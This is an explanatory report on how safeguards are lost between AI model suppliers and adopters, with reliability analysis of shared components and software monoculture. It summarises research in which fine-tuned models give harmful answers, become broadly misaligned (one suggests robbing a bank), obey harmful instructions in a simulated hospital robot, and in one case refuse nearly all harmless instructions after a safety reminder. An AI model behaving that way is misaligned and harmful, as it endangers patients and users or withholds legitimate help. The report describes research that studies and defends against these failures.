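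Licence restrictions on a model often don't carry over to the applications built on it. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models on the sharing site Hugging Face to the applications that used them. In 35.5% of cases, the application's developers had dropped restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a more permissive licence. The next developer may therefore never learn that a restriction exists, although the figure doesn't measure how many applications do something forbidden. The supplier could in principle sue over a breach, but it would first have to find out about it, and it can't switch off a downloaded copy.

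### Assumptions that the adopter has to check

Carmakers face a similar problem with parts that suppliers design before they know which car will contain them. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier can't analyse the whole car, so it makes assumptions about what the car will need from the part and what the rest of the car will do. It designs the part to fit these assumptions and gives them to the carmaker in writing.

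Suppose a chipmaker sells a processor for electronic brakes and assumes that if the processor freezes, a separate circuit will detect this within 10 milliseconds and switch the brakes to a safe backup. The carmaker has to check this assumption against its own design. If its circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the carmaker can fit a faster one, ask for a different processor, or show by analysis that the extra delay is harmless. If it does none of these, the chipmaker's safety work no longer supports the claim that the brakes are safe, even though the chip works as promised.

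ISO 26262 is voluntary, and the supplier usually has no way to inspect the finished car. Carmakers are the main enforcers. They require the standard in their purchase contracts and need the supplier's documents for their own safety case, so they have a reason to read the supplier's assumptions about how the part will be used. They also decide whether those assumptions hold for their car, since they know details such as how fast its backup circuit is.

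The approach would have helped with the date problem in the earlier example of the bank, the clinic and the carmaker. The model's supplier could have stated that it had tested the model only with dates in the form 2026-04-03, and the clinic could then have converted its patients' dates before sending them. But a brake processor has a narrow job, whereas adopters can use a foundation model in ways its supplier never imagined. The supplier therefore could not list every assumption, and adopters might not read a long list. In some places the law also requires suppliers to give adopters certain information.

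### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In all these cases the supplier wanted something from adopters that were no more powerful than it was. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two restrictions in its dealings with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any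 lawful use. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors when they use Claude for Pentagon work.

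The department says it needs AI models for all lawful purposes. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, writes that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. A democratic argument also supports the department's position. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a contract clause gives a private company a further veto that voters cannot remove. An officer might also worry about discovering during an operation that the supplier reads a clause differently.

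Anthropic wanted assurances against two particular uses. The department could have declined to buy, but the company objects that it went further. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands.

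The courts have disagreed, partly because the department used two separate legal powers. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk covered by that law.

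Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the full court does, Anthropic's rule survived only in the narrow sense that the company kept its two prohibitions, because the Pentagon ordered its products out. If the Pentagon buys another model on "any lawful use" terms, the prohibitions will have no effect on what it does. The Pentagon's own condition spread much as a supplier's does. A contractor that did not object to Anthropic's terms still had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

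### One firm's rules for everyone

The case for letting suppliers set a high common minimum is strongest for adopters that would otherwise do very little. A small company, for example, gets filters it could not have built itself. A firm that adds a costly precaution on its own may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, but if both get the precaution from the same supplier, neither gains by leaving it out.

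However, a supplier's rules are written by a few people who have commercial interests and a limited view of how adopters use the product. Klyman warns that strict enforcement of AI usage policies can hinder researchers and prevent beneficial uses. The minimum standard may also be less widely shared than it looks, because a customer as large as the Pentagon can negotiate the terms or punish a supplier for refusing to change them, while a clinic has to accept them as written. The rules then restrict small adopters most, even where a large one could do far more damage.

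PhotoDNA is the easiest of these cases to defend. Almost everyone agrees about the harm it targets, and Microsoft gave the software away. Companies also have alternatives, and 17 members of the Tech Coalition reported having their own matching systems. Cases are harder to defend when the rule is more contested or the supplier is harder to replace. For example, a firm that dislikes its AI supplier's policy can often switch to another supplier, but a phone maker that dislikes Google's policy has much less choice.

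Governments make unpopular safety rules too, but people have more ways to get rid of them. From September 1973, the US government required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it and complained to Congress, and the requirement was gone by the end of October 1974. If a dominant supplier had built the same device into every ignition system, drivers could have complained only to the carmakers, who would have had to ask the supplier to remove it.

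## How safeguards are lost between supplier and product

A supplier's safety work on an AI model may not apply when an adopter uses the model for something the supplier didn't test, as with the brake processor in the earlier example. Adopters may also change a component or install fixes for it months late. And they may skip a test because they believe the supplier has done it, while the supplier expects them to do it.

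### Refusing in a chat but not in a robot

A model that refuses openly malicious requests may still answer a dangerous question that sounds professional. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as lethal doses and covert poisoning. They phrased about 40% of them as if a professional were asking, and an OpenAI model judged the answers. Among three general-purpose assistants of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.7% and Mistral-7B-Instruct to 38.9%. Newer versions aren't always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the questions and GPT-5.5 to 4.1%.

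Moving a model from conversation to action is a bigger change. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. On average, the models broke medical ethics rules in 54.4% of cases. All 17 Llama models did so in more than 60% of cases, although a Llama model had been very careful with the medical questions.

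This comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests. A model may be less likely to refuse an order to stand in a nurse's way than a question about poison. Still, a hospital that chose its robot's software based on the first test could have been unpleasantly surprised by the results of the second.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

An adopter who fine-tunes a model for a harmless task can weaken its refusals, because fine-tuning changes many of the same parameters that the supplier adjusted when training the model to refuse harmful requests.

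The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them harmful requests. Li and colleagues later compared a Llama model with two medical versions of it. The rates in the table come from two different tests, so only the change within each row means much.

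| Original model | Fine-tuned on | Harmful or unsafe answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medicine (UltraMedical) | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medicine (Medical-Finetuned) | 1.6% | 4.8% |

The share of UltraMedical's answers that gave concrete, usable instructions for doing harm also rose, from 1.5% to 47.5%. The share hardly changed for the other medical version, so medical training doesn't necessarily cause such a large increase.

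Adopters can mix examples of refusals into their training data, but this only partly works. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%. Newer methods restrict how fine-tuning can change the parts of a model involved in refusing. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes one that kept refusal rates high after training on medical exam questions, with slightly lower medical performance.

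There is also good evidence that fine-tuning does not consistently make models less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council trained four small models on tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. They checked each model's safety after every pass through the training data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. After five passes, only the smallest model was less safe on average than at the start, and one was safer. Qi and colleagues normally stopped after a single pass, which may explain part of the disagreement.

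Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a flaw in the safety measurement. Some of their models had learned to answer all questions, even dangerous ones, with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam. The automatic judge marked many of these useless answers as unsafe.

The safety results for UltraMedical models depend on the test. In the robot experiment, Nakao and Takemoto found that these models broke the rules less often than the models they came from, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. An adopter therefore can't tell from the type of training whether its own version has become safer or more dangerous.

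### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning sometimes changes far more than what a model refuses to do. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then got the same effect by training models on bad advice. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on the correct answers did not produce the effect. But when a GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

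They looked for the cause by comparing activity inside the model before and after training. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. So the model seems to learn to act like a bad character in general, and giving bad car advice is one of the things this character does.

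Many adopters have training data that nobody has checked, though few would deliberately train a model on bad advice. With code, mild misalignment appeared when three quarters of the training answers were subtly wrong, but with health answers a quarter was enough. A clinic's own messages are unlikely to contain that many errors, though answers copied from an internet forum might.

Models vary a good deal in how easily further training misaligns them. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both runs. All 12 became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, but this is weaker evidence of a general change because many of the test questions were about safety and harm, which the medical training had directly affected. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful, which is better evidence.

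Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. With code, this usually prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task, but with medical advice it never did.

More recent experiments have found high rates of misaligned answers in small models too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before this training, over 95% of its answers were aligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% on questions outside the training field for models trained on medical, financial or sports advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 training datasets from this and related research, 41 of which reportedly cause the effect. Researchers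 are more likely to publish and reuse datasets that worked, so this doesn't mean that most bad data would cause it.

Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data may help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%. Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o with a few hundred good examples. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that both the misalignment and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. An adopter that has trained on bad data would therefore do better to return to the supplier's original model than to rely on a few good examples to repair its own.

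### Repairs that arrive late

An adopter that changes nothing can still lose protection by falling behind on updates. In a classic study, *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues measured how quickly patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs reached users. They used five years of data from Symantec security software on 8.4 million Windows computers to work out which versions of the programs each computer had.

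Eighty of these vulnerabilities were in code that two of the programs shared. Patches for both programs came out on the same day in only seven cases. The median gap was 11 days and the longest was 118. The first patch can increase the danger to users of the second program, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

However, 69 of the 80 flaws affected Firefox and Thunderbird, both from Mozilla, and three more affected two Adobe products. The figures are therefore weak evidence about delays between separate companies. They mostly show that a single organisation can take a week or two to fix a flaw in one of its products after fixing it in another.

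Users then have to install the repair. Repairs typically took 45 days to reach half the vulnerable computers. Someone who had updated one program might reasonably think the problem was solved, although the same flaw remained in another program on the same machine. Some delay is still sensible. Dumitraș (2015), one of Nappa's co-authors, points out that fast updates give attackers less time but are more likely to break other software that depends on the old version.

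The chain of companies was longer for Android phones, where a repair to one of the open-source projects inside Android had to go through Google, then the phone's manufacturer and often the network operator. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) used data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of these devices were exposed to at least one of 11 critical vulnerabilities. This figure excludes devices that had received an update that might have contained the repair. Devices received only 1.26 updates a year on average.

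Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers caused most of the delay, rather than Google, the operators or the users. Google's Nexus phones, which could get updates directly from Google, scored 5.17 out of 10 for security, against 2.87 for Android as a whole. Exposed phones were not necessarily attacked, and these figures are now out of date. By October 2015 Google and Samsung had committed to monthly security updates, according to the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2015), and Google later added minimum update requirements to its licences.

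AI models add a difficulty that phones don't have. An adopter that has fine-tuned a downloaded model can't simply install the supplier's next version, because that version doesn't include the adopter's fine-tuning. The adopter has to fine-tune the new version and repeat its tests, which is a good reason to delay the update.

### Who tested the finished product?

In 2015 the security firm FoxGlove drew attention to a serious flaw that affected many open-source projects. Naked Security (2017) recounts that everyone assumed the projects would fix it, but many didn't. In March 2016 a Google researcher noticed that the flaw remained and began fixing other people's code. She recruited colleagues, but there was more to fix than they could manage. That year the flaw played a part in ransom attacks on a Baltimore hospital and San Francisco's transport agency.

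Suppliers and adopters can both assume that safety testing has been covered. The supplier publishes safety results for its own model, and the adopter tests its modified version's medical performance, but perhaps neither checks whether the modified version still refuses what it should. Medical performance alone can be misleading. In the *RefusalGuard* experiment, ordinary fine-tuning slightly improved exam results but greatly weakened refusals.

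*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model probably don't know they are releasing a less safe one. This is an informed guess, since the study didn't survey developers. It also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could alter the safety results surprisingly often, so one good result may be luck.

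Suppose a supplier has tested a general assistant in English. A Polish health company fine-tunes it through the supplier's API to give medical advice in Polish.

| What the supplier's tests showed | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| The servers keep customers' data separate | Yes, if the company uses the same servers in the same way |
| The filter on the servers blocks most dangerous English messages | Yes for similar messages in English, because fine-tuning doesn't change the filter; unknown for Polish |
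| The model refuses most dangerous English requests | No, fine-tuning may have changed this even in English |
| The model rarely refuses harmless requests | No, patients ask about overdoses and poisons for good reasons |
| The model passes an English medical exam | Only as a reason to try it; the company still has to check Polish drug names and guidelines |

The company can find out what has changed by asking the original model and its own version the same dangerous questions in both languages. Suppose the original gives unsafe answers to 2% of them in English and 6% in Polish, and the fine-tuned version to 5% and 20%. The supplier's figure of 2% was correct, but the rate in the product that patients use is 20%, ten times the supplier's figure. If the company had tested its version only in English, it would have found a rate of 5% and might have been satisfied.

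It would also need Polish-speaking doctors to read some of the answers, since automatic judges can be wrong. Li and colleagues say their medical test needs more linguistic variety, so a ready-made test may not be enough. Qi and colleagues put the duty on the adopter. They say a company fine-tuning a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, should invest as much in safety as the supplier did. That is a lot to ask of a small company, but it could start cheaply by repeating the supplier's published tests.

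### Safeguards that adopters add

Adopters also know things about their users that suppliers can't. A hospital can require staff to log in, so that its assistant answers a pharmacist's question about lethal doses but not a stranger's. It can also pass urgent messages to a nurse, or restrict a public assistant to booking appointments. A product with these protections could be safer than the original model, even if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

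The available comparisons only partly test this, because they cover models and simple additions rather than finished products that involve nurses and logins. In the robot experiment, 7 of 14 medical models broke the rules less often than their general-purpose counterparts, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Nakao and Takemoto also edited the prompts of the 17 worst models to include a reminder to behave responsibly, but violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder made one medical model almost useless, raising its refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%.

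Extra filters are more effective, but they can block many legitimate questions. Li and colleagues tested several on their dangerous questions and on 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. Meta's Llama Guard caught 98.6% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocked 7.4% of the ordinary ones. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 46.0% and wrongly blocked 0.2%.

At those rates, if a medical service received 100,000 questions, 100 of them dangerous, Llama Guard would stop about 99 of the dangerous questions and nearly 7,400 ordinary ones. OpenAI's tool would stop 46 dangerous questions and about 200 ordinary ones. The operator of a public chatbot might reasonably choose Llama Guard. A hospital whose doctors need quick answers about sedatives might choose OpenAI's tool and rely on its logins to keep out unauthorized users.

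## How a shared component changes the odds of joint failure

Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one fails each year, whether or not the products share a component. If they have nothing in common, no more than two fail in most years. If they all depend on one component that has the same 1% chance of failing, none fail in most years, but about once a century all 100 fail together.

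### How much the number of failures varies

Let *n* be the number of products and *p* the chance that each one fails. Each product scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the number of failures is the sum of the scores. The *variance* of a quantity measures how widely it spreads around its average. The variance of one product's score is *p*(1 − *p*).

If the products are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, *np*(1 − *p*). If they tend to fail together, every pair adds something extra. Let *r* be the correlation between any two products' scores, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Each pair then has a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum includes the covariance of A with B and also that of B with A, so it contains *n*(*n* − 1) of these terms:

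Variance of the number of failures = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If one product has failed, the chance that another has failed too is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1% and *r* is 0.3, that chance is about 31%.

The table applies the formula to the 100 products. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation *r* | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one failure |
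|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5.5 | Depends on what causes the correlation |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 1% |

Because the formula multiplies *r* by *n* − 1, even a weak correlation matters when there are many products. A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice between two products, but it nearly doubles the variance for 100 products.

The fall from 63% to 1% is good news for some people. A factory that needs all 100 of its machines to be working would rather they failed together, because a failure would then stop it in one year in a hundred instead of nearly two in three. A town with several ambulance services would rather their radios failed separately, because it can cope when one service's radios fail but not when every service's radios fail at once.

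The correlation also doesn't determine how bad a bad year will be. Suppose there is a 0.3% chance each year that a shared component stops all 100 products, and each product also has a 0.7% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The correlation is then about 0.3, and the chance of at least one failure is 51%. Now suppose 3.3% of years are difficult, each product has a 31% chance of failing in a difficult year, and nothing fails in other years. The expected number of failures and the correlation are practically the same as before, but the chance of any failure is only 3.3%, and a difficult year stops about 31 products, practically never all 100. Someone planning emergency cover would need to know which situation they were in, and couldn't work it out from *r*.

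### When a more reliable component does more harm

A supplier can often afford to build a better component than its adopters could. Suppose the shared component is a tenth as likely to fail as each separate one, so that it has a 0.1% chance each year of stopping all 100 products. The expected number of product failures is then 0.1 a year, against 1 with independent components. If each product failure does the same amount of harm no matter how many other products fail with it, the shared component is the better choice.

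The result can change if harm grows faster than the number of failures, *k*. If harm grows as *k* squared, the shared component's expected harm is 0.1% of 10,000, or 10. The expected harm for the independent components is the variance of *k* plus the square of its average, or about 2. To break even, the shared component would have to be about 50 times as reliable as the others, rather than ten. But if harm grows only as *k* to the power of 1.5, the shared component is still the better choice, with expected harm of 1.0 against 1.4.

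Queues for repairs are one reason harm can grow this way. Suppose a repair firm can fix five products a day. If one product fails, its owner loses a day. If all 100 fail at once, the last five owners wait 20 days, and the owners lose 1,050 days between them. The expected loss is then 1.05 days a year with the shared component and 1.00 with independent ones, so the tenfold improvement in reliability does not reduce the expected loss. If the firm can fix only one product a day, the expected loss is 5.05 days a year with the shared component and 1.5 with independent ones.

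A lack of substitutes has a similar effect. When one bank's payment system stops, its customers can often use a card from another bank. If every bank runs the same system and it stops, customers may not be able to buy food.

Sometimes harm grows more slowly than *k*. A hundred firms with the same problem will probably notice it sooner than one firm would, and a supplier that hosts the component may be able to repair all their products at once. So the squared rule suits airbag inflators better than it suits a hosted AI model.

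### Why separate development doesn't ensure independence

Software engineers have tried to prevent joint failures through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The finished system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

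Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this multiplication is usually wrong. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and inputs that defeat one team are likely to defeat another. Let *q* be the chance that a randomly developed version fails on a given input. Two versions developed separately both fail on that input with probability *q* × *q*. The chance that they both fail on an input chosen at random is therefore the average of *q* squared over all inputs, which we can write as

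E[*q*²] = E[*q*]² + Var(*q*)

E[*q*] is the average of *q*, and Var(*q*) is its variance. If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be E[*q*]². Var(*q*) is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose a version's chance of failing, *q*, is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the remaining 1%. A single version fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0036%. In fact they both fail on 0.25%, about 70 times as often. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other has a 42% chance of failing too.

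The second version still helps in a system that fails only when both versions do, such as a nuclear reactor that either of two programs can shut down. In this example, it cuts the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.25%. With majority voting among three versions, the system fails on 0.5% of inputs, and adding more versions hardly changes that, because each version is as likely to be wrong as right on the hard inputs. If most teams got the hard inputs wrong, adding versions would eventually make the system less reliable, as Eckhardt and Lee also showed.

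Eckhardt and Lee's own illustration is less extreme. A single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of all possible versions to fail. Five versions with a majority vote then fail about 100 times less often than one. If versions failed independently, the improvement would be more than 100,000 times, and five versions would be enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion. In the illustration, that takes 17. Eckhardt and Lee made up these figures because nobody had measured how *q* varies between inputs. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem.

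### Choosing different methods on purpose

Teams that work separately may still have learned from the same textbooks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. If a version made by method A fails on a given input with probability *q*A, and one made by method B with probability *q*B, the chance that both fail on a random input is

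E[*q*A *q*B] = E[*q*A] E[*q*B] + Cov(*q*A, *q*B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the numbers are the same as before, but the 1% of inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa, both versions fail together on only 0.0011% of inputs. That is less than a third of the rate under independence. If the two methods share half of their hard inputs, the rate rises to 0.13%, which is 35 times the rate under independence. Using different methods is therefore very valuable if they have different weaknesses, but a modest overlap removes most of the benefit.

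Building two versions with different methods can't do worse, on average, than picking one of the methods at random and using it for both. But using the better method for both can still be the best choice if the other method is poor enough.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the trouble. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted conversations between its software and system engineers. Those conversations help catch errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise inherit. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

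### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students took part, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

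Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program they had checked extensively. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two cases. Shared teaching at one university can't explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved versions from both universities.

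One shared mistake was in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in every case where the second did.

Using separate versions improved reliability in the Knight and Leveson experiment, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they are useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that three versions with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as one, although some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 0.07% for one version and 0.004% for three. If the versions had failed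 independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.0001%, based on the published rates for the individual versions. The observed rate was more than 30 times higher.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students criticized the experiment, calling the programming process casual and the testing inadequate. They said that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In a later experiment at UCLA, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

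Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test. Different mistakes in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, and the UCLA team hadn't published the failure data needed to check for this. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ. A later study led by NASA, with one of the critics among its researchers, tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

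The critics had a stronger case on testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also examined 20 programs, found 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Better testing and clearer specifications may therefore reduce joint failures a good deal, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the programs fail independently.

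All this evidence comes from small programs. The longest program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had about 1,000 lines, and most of their students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not hold for other programs. But professionals learn from common sources too, and the one participant with more than ten years of scientific programming experience had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

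An engineer who can't assume that components fail independently has to measure how often the whole system fails, which is impractical for very reliable systems. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands without failing before engineers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. For one in a million, the number rises to 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software requires.

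Cost used to be the other main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. AI has now made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to generate many versions from one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one AI writes them all, Eckhardt and Lee's model applies, because the AI will probably find the same things hard each time. Using several AIs is closer to Littlewood and Miller's different methods, and how much it helps depends on how often the AIs make the same mistakes.

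### The argument over software monoculture

Unlike programmers who make the same mistake by accident, attackers deliberately look for shared weaknesses. In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* that Microsoft's dominance put everyone at risk, because an attack that worked on one Windows computer would work on nearly all of them. In the variance formula, such an attack pushes *r* close to 1.

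The report compared adding Apple, Linux and open-source software to introducing new strains of cotton against the boll weevil, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003). The trade association that published the report included competitors of Microsoft. Geer, one of the report's authors, left his employer, the security firm @Stake, which said it had not approved the report. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), Geer argued that farm monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser to survive.

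Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later found flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he wrote that running two operating systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and that one system configured by experts is far more secure than two configured by people who know less. He also thought the comparison with nature was misleading, because South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, and "two is little better than one".

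Whether two systems are little better than one, as Schneier says, depends on how harm is measured. Suppose 100 computers all run one system that has a 1% chance of a disastrous attack. If harm grows as the square of the number of computers that fail, the expected harm is 100. Splitting the computers equally between two independent systems, each with the same 1% risk, cuts it to about 50, while 100 independent systems would cut it to about 2. Schneier is right by that measure. But two systems also cut the chance of losing all 100 computers from 1% to 0.01%, which is a large improvement for a hospital that can keep running on half of them. The chance of losing at least some of them doubles to about 2%.

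That last figure matters a great deal if one break-in is enough. In 2007 the US Air Force planned to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers and asked for a workshop on the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008) reports the conclusions that the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider drew from the workshop. They distinguished three kinds of attack.

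| What the attacker exploits | If all the computers are the same | If the computers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in setting up a computer | Experts can prepare one careful set-up for everyone | Somebody is likely to get one of the set-ups wrong |
| Flaws in the software | One attack works everywhere | An attack works on only some computers |
| Trust between computers on a network | The attacker has only one kind of computer to try | The attacker can enter through the weakest kind and spread from there |

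Say an office uses five kinds of computer, each with a 10% chance of having a flaw that lets an attacker in. The chance that at least one kind has such a flaw is 41%. If the computers trust one another, an attacker who gets into one can reach the rest, so the office would be safer with only one kind.

Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with uniform computers, mainly because they believed set-up mistakes were the easiest and most common targets. They had no data on this but said the National Security Agency probably did. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the set-up mistakes were gone, which would make the uniform computers more dangerous.

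Artificial diversity can make computers that run the same software less likely to fall to the same attack. Many attacks depend on knowing exactly where a program keeps things in memory. Windows Vista could place parts of the operating system at random locations, so an attack designed for one computer would probably fail on the next. Staff would still see identical computers, and administrators could manage them in the same way. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense" and said the usual warnings about monocultures oversimplify.

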